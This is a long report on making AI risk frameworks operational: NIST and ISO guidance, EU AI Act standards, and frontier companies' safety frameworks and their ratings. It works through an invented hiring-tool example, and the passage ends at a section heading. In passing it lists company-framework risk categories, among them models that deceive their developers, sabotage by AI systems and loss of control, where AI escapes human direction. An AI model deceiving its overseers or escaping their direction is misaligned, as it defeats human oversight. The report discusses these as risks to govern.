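# Can AI Risk Assessment Frameworks Be Made Operational? Standards, Measurement, Auditing and Enforcement

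## What AI risk frameworks ask for and when they count as operational

An AI risk framework sets out how an organisation should find, judge and limit the harm its AI systems could cause. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written such frameworks, many since 2023. These frameworks borrow from older practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where engineers have long had to show that a product is safe enough to use. They largely agree on the steps but give far less detail on how to carry them out, so two organisations can follow the same framework and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

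A hazard is a source of potential harm, and risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk in nearly the same way in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses a broader definition in its general standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018). It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good surprises as well as bad ones, and a firm's profits as well as people's safety. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the narrower definition where human safety is at stake, and that definition is more useful here.

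Risk assessment means identifying risks, estimating their likelihood and severity, and comparing the result with what is acceptable. Inherent risk is the level of risk before any safeguards, and residual risk is the level that remains once they are in place.

### The stages of risk assessment

ISO 31000 puts this work in order, though organisations are meant to go round the stages more than once. Take an employer that receives 10,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that scores CVs and rejects the weakest. (The figures in this example are invented.)

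The employer starts by defining the scope, which covers the tool, the data behind it, the recruiters who use it and the applicants. The scope should also include foreseeable misuse, such as a manager using the scores to decide promotions. At this stage, before seeing any results, the employer also sets its criterion. Among qualified applicants, the rejection rate for people with a career gap may be at most two percentage points higher than the rate for everyone else.

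Identification means tracing the paths from a source to a harm. Suppose the vendor trained the tool on past hiring decisions, and past recruiters disliked gaps in employment. The hazard is the penalty for gaps that the tool has learned. The event is the rejection of a qualified applicant because of a gap, and the consequence is a lost chance at a job, often for parents and people who have been ill. The employer records this in a risk register, a running list of the risks it has found.

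In the analysis stage, the employer estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. Its recruiters judge a sample of applications without seeing the tool's scores, and the employer compares their judgments with the tool's. The tool rejects 5% of qualified applicants who have no gap and 15% of those who have one. If 1,000 qualified applicants a year have a gap, the penalty causes about 100 extra rejections, since 1,000 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 100. Severity is harder to express as a number. The employer might call a lost interview a moderate harm and a lost job after a long illness a serious one.

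Evaluation means comparing that result with the criterion. The ten-point difference exceeds the two-point limit, so the risk is unacceptable and the employer has to reduce it.

ISO 31000 calls the last stage risk treatment, and most AI documents call it mitigation. Safety engineers prefer changing the design to adding a guard, and a guard to a warning, because guards can fail and people may ignore warnings. So the employer first has the vendor retrain the tool without employment dates. The rejection rate for people with gaps falls only to 9%, because other details on a CV hint at a gap, and the difference is still four points. The employer then has recruiters reread every rejected application that shows a gap, which lowers the rate to 6%. The residual risk is now one point, or about ten people a year, and the employer can start using the tool. The employer had to measure again after each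 change because, as ISO notes, a control (its word for a measure that modifies risk) may not have the intended effect.

ISO 31000 does not specify the two-point limit, the choice to examine career gaps rather than age, or how the recruiters marked the sample. Another employer could set the limit at ten points, accept the same tool unchanged, and follow the standard just as faithfully.

A hiring tool is also an easy case because one employer uses it for one purpose. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, cannot list every use of their models. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the main AI-specific standards largely predate such models and address narrower systems.

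### Four kinds of document

The stages look similar across frameworks, but the frameworks differ in who writes them and what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

Voluntary guidance has the least force. NIST wrote its framework over 18 months with more than 240 contributing organisations and is now revising it, according to the agency's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. No organisation has to use the framework, and NIST states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning the most risk an organisation or society will accept. ISO 31000 is also guidance.

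Committees of international standards bodies write certifiable management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023. These standards are voluntary, but an organisation can ask an accredited auditor to check whether it meets one. If it does, it gets a certificate that it can show customers and could later lose.

Company safety frameworks set out how frontier AI developers say they will assess and limit severe risks from their own models. Each company writes the framework that binds it and can change the terms. *Published company policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and 2026.

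Laws can refer to any of these and give them legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but each developer defines its own thresholds, the levels of capability or risk that trigger a required action. A company's promises can therefore become legal duties even though the company chooses most of their content. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act.

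### How company safety frameworks arose

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR, proposed that AI developers decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would require them to stop or add protections. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy, effective 19 September 2023, and thanked the team for its advice. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It was modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms, with each level of model capability requiring a matching level of security and safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to put those protections in place.

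Six weeks later the company's chief executive described the policy to governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) called such policies a prototype for regulation but no substitute for it. He hoped governments would build testing and auditing regimes from the best parts of each policy.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned a practice of a few companies into a shared promise. Four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text archived by AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, and to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that, with safeguards, the remaining risk will stay below them. Companies may define thresholds by capabilities,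 estimates of risk or other factors, subject to one general requirement: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Five conditions for an operational framework

The Seoul requirement is close to what "operational" should mean, but it is incomplete, because outsiders' ability to detect a breach is of little use if nothing changes as a result. No standard settles the word's meaning, so this report uses the working test below. Later sections discuss its five conditions.

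1. The framework contains an observable criterion. "The tool must be fair" gives an assessor nothing definite to look for, while the employer's two-point limit does. Both sorts of wording can occur in one document. In its 2023 policy Anthropic placed a model in the third of its safety levels if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tests of autonomy, which anyone with the tests can observe. A model also belonged there if access to it "would substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, and that phrase needs a good deal more definition before two people could apply it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, show the form a criterion can take when it refers to harm directly: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

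2. Different assessors can measure it and get similar results. If one team of recruiters finds 1,000 qualified applicants with career gaps and another team finds 600 in the same pile, the two-point limit settles very little. NIST listed the lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk among the obstacles in 2023. The difficulty persists for evaluations, the structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Ziosi and colleagues report that their results can shift with small differences in how the tester words a prompt or sets up the test.

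3. A decision follows from the result. The organisation states beforehand what it will do if the measurement falls on the wrong side of the line, whether that is to delay, to add safeguards or to withdraw the system. Without such a rule a bad result merely opens a discussion, and the people who want to launch will take part in it.

4. An outsider can check the record. The record has to include the scope, the assumptions, the methods and any later changes, since a bare verdict of "acceptable" cannot be checked. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the published company frameworks, concluded that their commitments are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

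5. Failure to follow the framework has a consequence. This could be a fine, a lost certificate or a cancelled contract. The Seoul commitments contain no penalty, and their record is what one might expect. The original signatories promised to publish frameworks by the following summit, which France held in February 2025. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of such documents, still listed four of those sixteen companies as having published none: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

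A framework can meet all five conditions and still permit too much harm. An employer that set its limit at twenty points, measured carefully, kept good records and punished breaches would have an operational framework, but its hiring tool would still be bad. How strict the criterion should be is a separate question that is harder to settle by inspection.

There are also reasons not to press for exact criteria too early. NIST warns that people can oversimplify measures, game them or come to rely on them in unexpected ways. Microsoft's framework, in a passage that METR quotes, defends qualitative thresholds because they leave room for judgement while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. These are stronger arguments against false precision than against the five conditions, because a criterion in words passes the test if assessors who apply it separately tend to agree. One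 could test "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in company frameworks for the extra help a model gives an attacker, by giving several teams the same evidence and seeing whether they agree.

### Three kinds of open problem

When a framework fails one of these conditions, the remedy depends on the cause. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for frontier AI and listed the questions that remain open. They label each question as a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of something on which people already agree. They deliberately propose no solutions, but the three labels suggest different ones.

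Where consensus is lacking, nobody yet knows the right method. One open question is how to design capability tests that stay valid and reproducible as models improve. Another is whether "unlearning", a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, lasts when an attacker tries to restore that knowledge. Answering these questions requires research with experiments that other groups can repeat. A regulator who wrote a detailed testing rule today might only make a weak method mandatory.

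When AI practice conflicts with established risk management, someone has to decide which should change. The traditional process assumes that an organisation can say what its system is for and where the system ends. An employer can do that for a hiring tool, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot, because other firms adapt the model and build it into their own products. More experiments will not resolve this, because the model has no fixed boundary to find. Either standards bodies, developers and safety engineers have to rework the traditional process, for instance by dividing the assessment among the firms in the supply chain, or developers have to change their practice to fit it.

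Poor implementation is mostly a matter of incentives and effort. Guidance already directs organisations to consider foreseeable misuse when scoping an assessment, yet Ziosi and colleagues find that most do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Organisations could start doing so without new research, but customers, auditors or regulators have to attach consequences to the omission.

A count of the labels gives 39 open problems: 19 conflicts with established practice, 12 failures of implementation and 8 gaps in consensus. Five of the eight gaps are in the analysis stage, where assessors estimate likelihood and severity, and none concerns setting criteria or deciding whether to accept a risk. This suggests that most obstacles to making frameworks operational are not due to missing science. However, the authors describe their list as illustrative and warn that a stage with few listed problems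 may simply be one that researchers understand poorly.

The labels also obscure how some of the problems depend on each other. Companies apply their criteria for acceptable risk inconsistently, which is labelled a failure of implementation. How to define those criteria in terms of actual harms is labelled separately, as a conflict with established practice. But companies can hardly apply a criterion consistently if nobody has defined it, so enforcement alone would not fix the first problem without progress on the second.

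## Turning NIST and ISO guidance into requirements that can be checked

NIST and ISO write for hospitals and banks as well as for the employer with the hiring tool, so they describe good practice in terms broad enough to apply to all of them. The employer still has to turn that guidance into a decision about one tool.

### How NIST built its framework

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and accountability. Map covers the setting where a system will be used and the risks that arise there. Measure covers testing for and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. NIST treats Govern as informing the other three functions, and expects risk management to continue throughout a system's life.

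Each function breaks down into categories and then into subcategories. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) lists 72 subcategories, each describing a condition that should hold. Under Govern 1.3, for example, the organisation should have procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance.

The Playbook, an online companion, explains the subcategories and suggests actions for each. One item under Manage calls for deciding whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed, which is the decision the employer faces. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook page for that function, recommends formally weighing the system's risks against its benefits and considering whether AI is the right solution. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't give the employer a rule for deciding whether to proceed.

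In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which adapts the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks, from confidently stated falsehoods to help with chemical and biological weapons, and suggests just over 200 actions. The profile is more specific than the framework about which risks to look for, but no more specific about how much risk is acceptable. Its wording on safety, reproduced on the *MEASURE 2.6* page of the compliance website myctrl.tools, still sets the limit at whatever "risk tolerance" the organisation has chosen.

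*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's framework, gives several reasons why AI risk is hard to measure. Laboratory results may differ from results in real use, a developer and its customer may use different metrics, and there is often no human baseline for comparison. Without knowing how often recruiters rejected qualified people with career gaps before the hiring tool arrived, nobody can say whether its original 15% rejection rate was better or worse than theirs. NIST also expects the acceptable level of risk to vary by use and change over time. It acknowledges that where people cannot settle on that level, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable.

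The current revision may not change this. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those deletions affects measurement or tolerance. NIST says the revision is in progress and that it will update the Playbook only afterwards.

A planned NIST profile for critical infrastructure could be more specific because its readers have more in common. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in the concept note *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* of 7 April, propose covering AI in ordinary information technology and in the control systems that run physical equipment. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), in *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors and invites operators to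 help shape the text. Engineers in those sectors already work with numerical reliability targets, so the profile could adopt some of them. However, ANSI describes the profile as a guide to practices for operators "to consider", which suggests that it too will be voluntary.

### Rewriting one subcategory for the hiring tool

MEASURE 2.6 reads more like a pass-or-fail test than most of the framework. According to the NIST text reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.6*, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks identified under Map. The system "is demonstrated to be safe", its residual risk stays within the risk tolerance, and it can fail safely, particularly when used beyond its knowledge limits. The safety metrics cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times when the system fails.

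Almost every important term here leaves something to decide. "Regularly" could mean weekly or every other year, and the organisation chooses its own risk tolerance. The meanings of "knowledge limits" and "fail safely" depend on the system. For the hiring tool, a CV in a language outside its training data is beyond its knowledge limits, and failing safely could mean sending that CV to a recruiter unscored.

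Elsewhere in the framework, NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The organisation still has to define those conditions. A lost job interview does not clearly fit any of these four harms, but the employer in this example chooses to count it because losing the chance of a job can damage a person's health and livelihood.

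The word "demonstrated" doesn't specify how statistically certain the result must be. Suppose the employer's final figures came from a sample of 400 qualified applicants with a career gap and 400 without. The tool and the recruiters together rejected 24 (6%) of those with a gap and 20 (5%) of those without. The one-point difference is within the two-point limit, but it amounts to only four people. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94/400 + 0.05 × 0.95/400) ≈ 0.032, or about three points, so the true difference could be around four points, twice the limit. To reduce the margin to one point, the employer would need about 4,000 people in each group, but only 1,000 qualified applicants with a gap apply each year.

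The employer can overcome the shortage by testing pairs of CVs. It takes 1,000 CVs from qualified applicants without a gap, makes a copy of each with a gap added, and runs both versions through the whole process, including the recruiters' rereading. Suppose that only the version with a gap fails in 15 pairs, and only the version without one fails in 5. The net difference is again one percentage point, since (15 − 5)/1,000 = 0.01. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, most of the chance variation cancels out, and the margin of error falls to 1.96 × √(15 + 5 − 10²/1,000)/1,000 ≈ 0.009. The upper end of the range is then 1.9 points, which is within the limit.

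Paired CVs can miss some effects of career gaps, because real gaps leave other traces on a CV that an edited copy may lack. Such traces kept the retrained tool's rejection rate at 9%, so the employer also monitors rejection rates among real applicants.

The table sets out the employer's finished requirement beside one that a second team might write for the same tool. (All the choices are invented.)

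| | The employer | The second team |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Rejection rate with a gap minus rejection rate without one | Acceptance rate with a gap divided by acceptance rate without one |
| Test set | 1,000 pairs of CVs, and 100 CVs in languages outside the training data | 200 past applications, which the vendor selects |
| Limit | At most 2 points, including the margin of error; at least 98 of the 100 foreign-language CVs reach a recruiter | At least 0.8 |
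| Frequency | Before first use, every three months and after any change to the tool; monthly check of real applicants | Once a year |
| Responsible person | Head of recruitment, who switches off automatic rejection within one working day of a breach | Vendor's account manager, who raises any breach when the contract comes up for renewal |
| Record | CVs, scores, recruiters' judgments, calculations and any change to the limit | One-page summary |

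The second team's limit applies the ratio from the "four-fifths rule" to career gaps. US enforcement agencies adopted this rule of thumb in 1978 to spot discrimination by race, sex or ethnicity in hiring. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Before the employer made any changes, the tool accepted 95% of qualified applicants without a gap and 85% of those with one. If the vendor's sample shows the same rates, the ratio is 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.89, and the tool passes easily. The employer found the same tool unacceptable and changed the process twice before using it. Yet the second team can also say that it evaluates the tool regularly, has set a risk tolerance and stays within it.

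A team could avoid the limit by arguing that, under NIST's definition of "safe", unfair rejection is not a safety risk and belongs under MEASURE 2.11, which covers fairness and bias. That subcategory calls for teams to evaluate these risks and document the results, but doesn't require them to keep the risks below a tolerance.

### What an ISO certificate attests

An organisation that wants outside confirmation of its practice can use ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its AI work. The organisation must set criteria for acceptable risk, assess and treat its AI risks, consider the effects on people and society, audit itself and have its managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify which ones it applies.

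NIST has published a table that matches its subcategories to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs Govern 1.3, on basing risk management on the organisation's risk tolerance, with the ISO clauses on risk assessment and treatment. Those clauses leave the organisation to set the criteria, so neither the subcategory nor the clauses give a specific limit.

A certification audit can still show whether the employer follows its own rules. The auditor reads the employer's procedures, interviews staff and samples records. If the head of recruitment skipped two of the quarterly tests, or ignored a breach, a competent auditor should notice. The employer would then have to correct the problem or risk losing the certificate. The NIST framework provides neither this outside check nor a consequence for failing it.

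But the second team could earn the same certificate. Its auditor would find a criterion, an annual test, a named person and a record, all working as the team had planned. The certificate means that a management system meets the standard within a stated scope, which may be a single department. The auditor need not test the hiring tool, so the certificate does not establish that the tool is safe or fair. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, a client may not use its certificate to imply that the certifier has approved a product.

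Two companion standards support ISO/IEC 42001 certification without changing what the certificate means. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, explains how to apply ISO 31000 to AI and describes typical sources of AI risk. An organisation can use it to build the risk process that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, but it is guidance, so an organisation cannot be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to the requirements for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1 by covering auditors' knowledge of AI and the time an audit should take. This should prevent audits that are too short or carried out by people who know too little about AI, but the standard does not set a limit on harm for auditors to apply.

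A fair test of whether certification reduces harm would compare firms' outcomes, such as wrongful rejections, before and after certification and against those of similar firms without a certificate. The number of certificates would be a poor measure. Even the comparison of outcomes could mislead, because careful firms may be more likely to seek certification.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union has tried to go further by connecting technical standards to legal duties. Its AI Act classifies certain uses of AI, including hiring, as high-risk and requires providers of such systems to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The Act states these duties in general terms, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these standards as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. The Commission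 requests them, and recognised European standards bodies write them. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021.

Providers have a strong reason to use these standards. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a system that conforms to it has a legal presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start from the assumption that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider that doesn't use a standard has to show that its system meets those requirements.

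The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act reached its final form. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), the committee missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

Part of the explanation is that the committee, JTC 21, chose not to develop two central standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and its sister body, the IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee made this choice because of the "specificities of the European context". One difference is that ISO 31000 deals with an organisation's objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee therefore had to write more itself and get national bodies to agree on questions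 of law and values as well as engineering.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC also allowed drafts to skip a formal vote. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

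EN 18286 is the first standard written for the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on the provider's quality management system, and covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It leaves the risk assessment itself to another standard. Given that scope, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) makes a large claim in declaring that it "changes everything".

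That other standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page with a preview of the text, shows that the draft departs far from ISO's approach and expressly excludes managing the risks that organisations face. The draft counts interference with a fundamental right as harm even when the person suffers no loss. An unfair rejection that interferes with an applicant's right to equal treatment is therefore a harm even if the applicant finds a better job the next day. This definition of harm closes a loophole in NIST's definition of "safe".

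The draft also places more requirements on whoever sets the limit. It defines acceptable risk as the level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so a provider cannot justify a limit by its own appetite for risk alone. It has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on the evidence behind those criteria. The test plan goes into a risk management file, which an outside assessor can inspect. The provider, which in the hiring example is the vendor that sells the tool, is responsible for all this. A vendor that chose the four-fifths ratio would have to defend it with evidence, and an assessor might reject the defence, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels" that either could refer to.

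The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and the catalogue lists its publication date as 30 March 2027, which is later than the accelerated target. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, lists a public comment period that ended on 11 November and prices from €173.40. People whose job applications the standard would affect may therefore be asked to pay to read the draft before they can comment on it.

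A non-governmental organisation also complained to the European Ombudsman about private bodies' control over rules with legal effect, saying the Commission had not done enough to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She noted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

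The standards that were supposed to explain the legal duties were not ready as the deadline approached. Most high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. In the officially published text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators blamed delayed standards and late national arrangements for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Rules for uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

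The new timetable is still tight. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the risk management standard appears at the end of March 2027 and takes as long to gain legal effect, hiring-tool vendors will have about five months to work with a recognised version before their duties begin.

### How much guidance should leave open

The hiring example shows why the European standards bodies could not easily have avoided the delay by settling on some numbers. A popular employer might accept only 5% of qualified applicants without a career gap and 3.5% of those with one. The difference is 1.5 points, which passes the two-point limit, but the ratio is 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule. The original tool failed the two-point limit but passed the four-fifths rule. Neither limit works well for every employer, let alone for a hospital's diagnostic software, and a body that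 imposed either one on everybody would permit some bad systems and forbid some good ones.

Open wording also stays usable longer. NIST carried MEASURE 2.6 over from its 2023 framework to the Generative AI Profile almost unchanged, although the systems were very different. A list of test questions for the chatbots of 2023 would be of little use by now, and a legislature or an international committee may need years to replace it.

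Open-ended guidance never settles whether a system should be allowed or refused. A customer who learns that an employer has worked through all 72 of NIST's subcategories still cannot tell whether the employer set a strict limit or a loose one, and a firm that sets a loose limit spends less on testing and repairs. When a law uses equally open-ended terms, even a conscientious vendor cannot tell how much work is enough.

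This is a good argument for setting numerical limits, but they need not be in the general framework. A body that deals only with hiring could choose the metric, test set and limit for hiring tools, and revise them every year or two without reopening everything else. The four-fifths rule shows that public agencies can agree on a number, even a rough one, for one narrow purpose. General standards would then cover the procedures that apply across uses, such as setting the limit before seeing the results and recording any later change to it. The European draft covers much of this. In July 2026, Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public website on standards, listed a checklist for managing AI risks among the committee's unfinished documents.

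General-purpose models don't yet have even a general European standard. According to the European Parliament briefing, as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write one and was pointing providers to the Code of Practice instead. The companies that build the most capable models have therefore done much of the work of choosing thresholds and tests for them.

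## What company safety frameworks commit to, and how they are rated

Company safety frameworks are narrower than NIST's or ISO's guidance. Most deal with a few severe dangers from the company's own models, so companies could be precise about what to test and how to respond to the results. Because the frameworks are public, outsiders have graded how precise they are.

### The parts most frameworks share

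METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The frameworks most often covered AI help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Some companies also watch for large-scale manipulation or models that deceive their developers.

In a typical framework, the company sets a threshold at a capability that would make a severe harm much easier to cause. It then evaluates its models, trying to draw out everything they can do (called elicitation). If a model reaches the threshold, the company must strengthen its security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and its safeguards, such as filters, to stop customers from misusing it. If these protections aren't ready, the company holds back the model or stops developing it. The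 framework also names the people who decide and explains how the company can change the framework.

Many frameworks lack some of these parts. METR found safeguards against misuse and some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, and security for model weights in eleven. Only nine contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven committed the company to full elicitation, which means testing for everything a model can do. Less thorough testing may miss that a model has crossed a threshold.

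### Three frameworks in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns automated research. The research threshold is the most exact. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It will also treat it as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if computing power and algorithmic efficiency together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, the gain would become 81-fold (9 × 9).

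Crossing a threshold no longer automatically obliges Anthropic to stop. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It does commit to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

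Anthropic now also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. If a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to judge it, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish comments.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, and during development if the model reaches "Critical". One threshold for self-improvement is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious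 risks.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026, the fourth version since May 2024. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point where a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update added earlier thresholds that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals.

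### Scoring twelve frameworks

Frameworks with the same components can differ greatly in how much they commit companies to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks in force in 2025 against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal, partly by the same people, that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

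Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. One criterion is whether the company has defined, at least in words, the most harm it will accept for each kind of risk. For misuse, xAI gives a figure of "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". xAI scored 50% because it gives no equivalent for loss of control, where AI systems escape human direction. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. Meta scored 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area.

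The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic had the highest total, about 34%, which is the average of its scores for identifying risks (26%), analysing and evaluating them (21%), treating them (41%) and governance (49%). OpenAI followed with 33% and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

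| Dimension | Median | Best practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 55 |

The governance gap is the largest, probably because AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear operators have had for decades. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices reach only 39%, which suggests that companies have less to copy. This fits the finding by Ziosi and colleagues that most gaps in scientific consensus concern how to estimate risk.

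The 54% figure shows that companies have been willing to write these commitments down, but it doesn't show that one company could carry them all out. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and G42 has several of the best scores in governance.

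Nearly all companies score low on some criteria. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on finding risks that nobody has yet listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI once promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk but dropped it from the later version of its framework. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since partly done so, stating in version 3.4 that external reviewers of its Risk Reports may publish anything, including criticism of the company, except confidential information.

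### Promises that are hard to break

Suppose the employer with the hiring tool had written that it "may consider" switching off automatic rejection after a failed test. If the tool fails and the employer keeps using it, the employer has met its commitment even if it never considered the change, and applicants can't tell whether it did.

Stelling and colleagues found this kind of wording throughout the frameworks, often at the points that matter most. If xAI judges the risks "material and unjustifiable", it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". G42 will seek outside advice on capabilities and safeguards "as deemed appropriate". In each case the company decides whether the condition holds, and therefore whether it must act.

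A company can also leave itself room to decide later by listing measures without committing to use them or saying how well they must work. OpenAI describes "potential safeguards" for models with High capability but doesn't promise to use them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and therefore concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

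Other promises depend on what competitors do. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could stay below it if a rival's were equally dangerous. To check this, an outsider would need to know about both models. Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies' standards could fall together, because each company that lowers its own lowers the baseline for the rest.

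### Commitments that weakened

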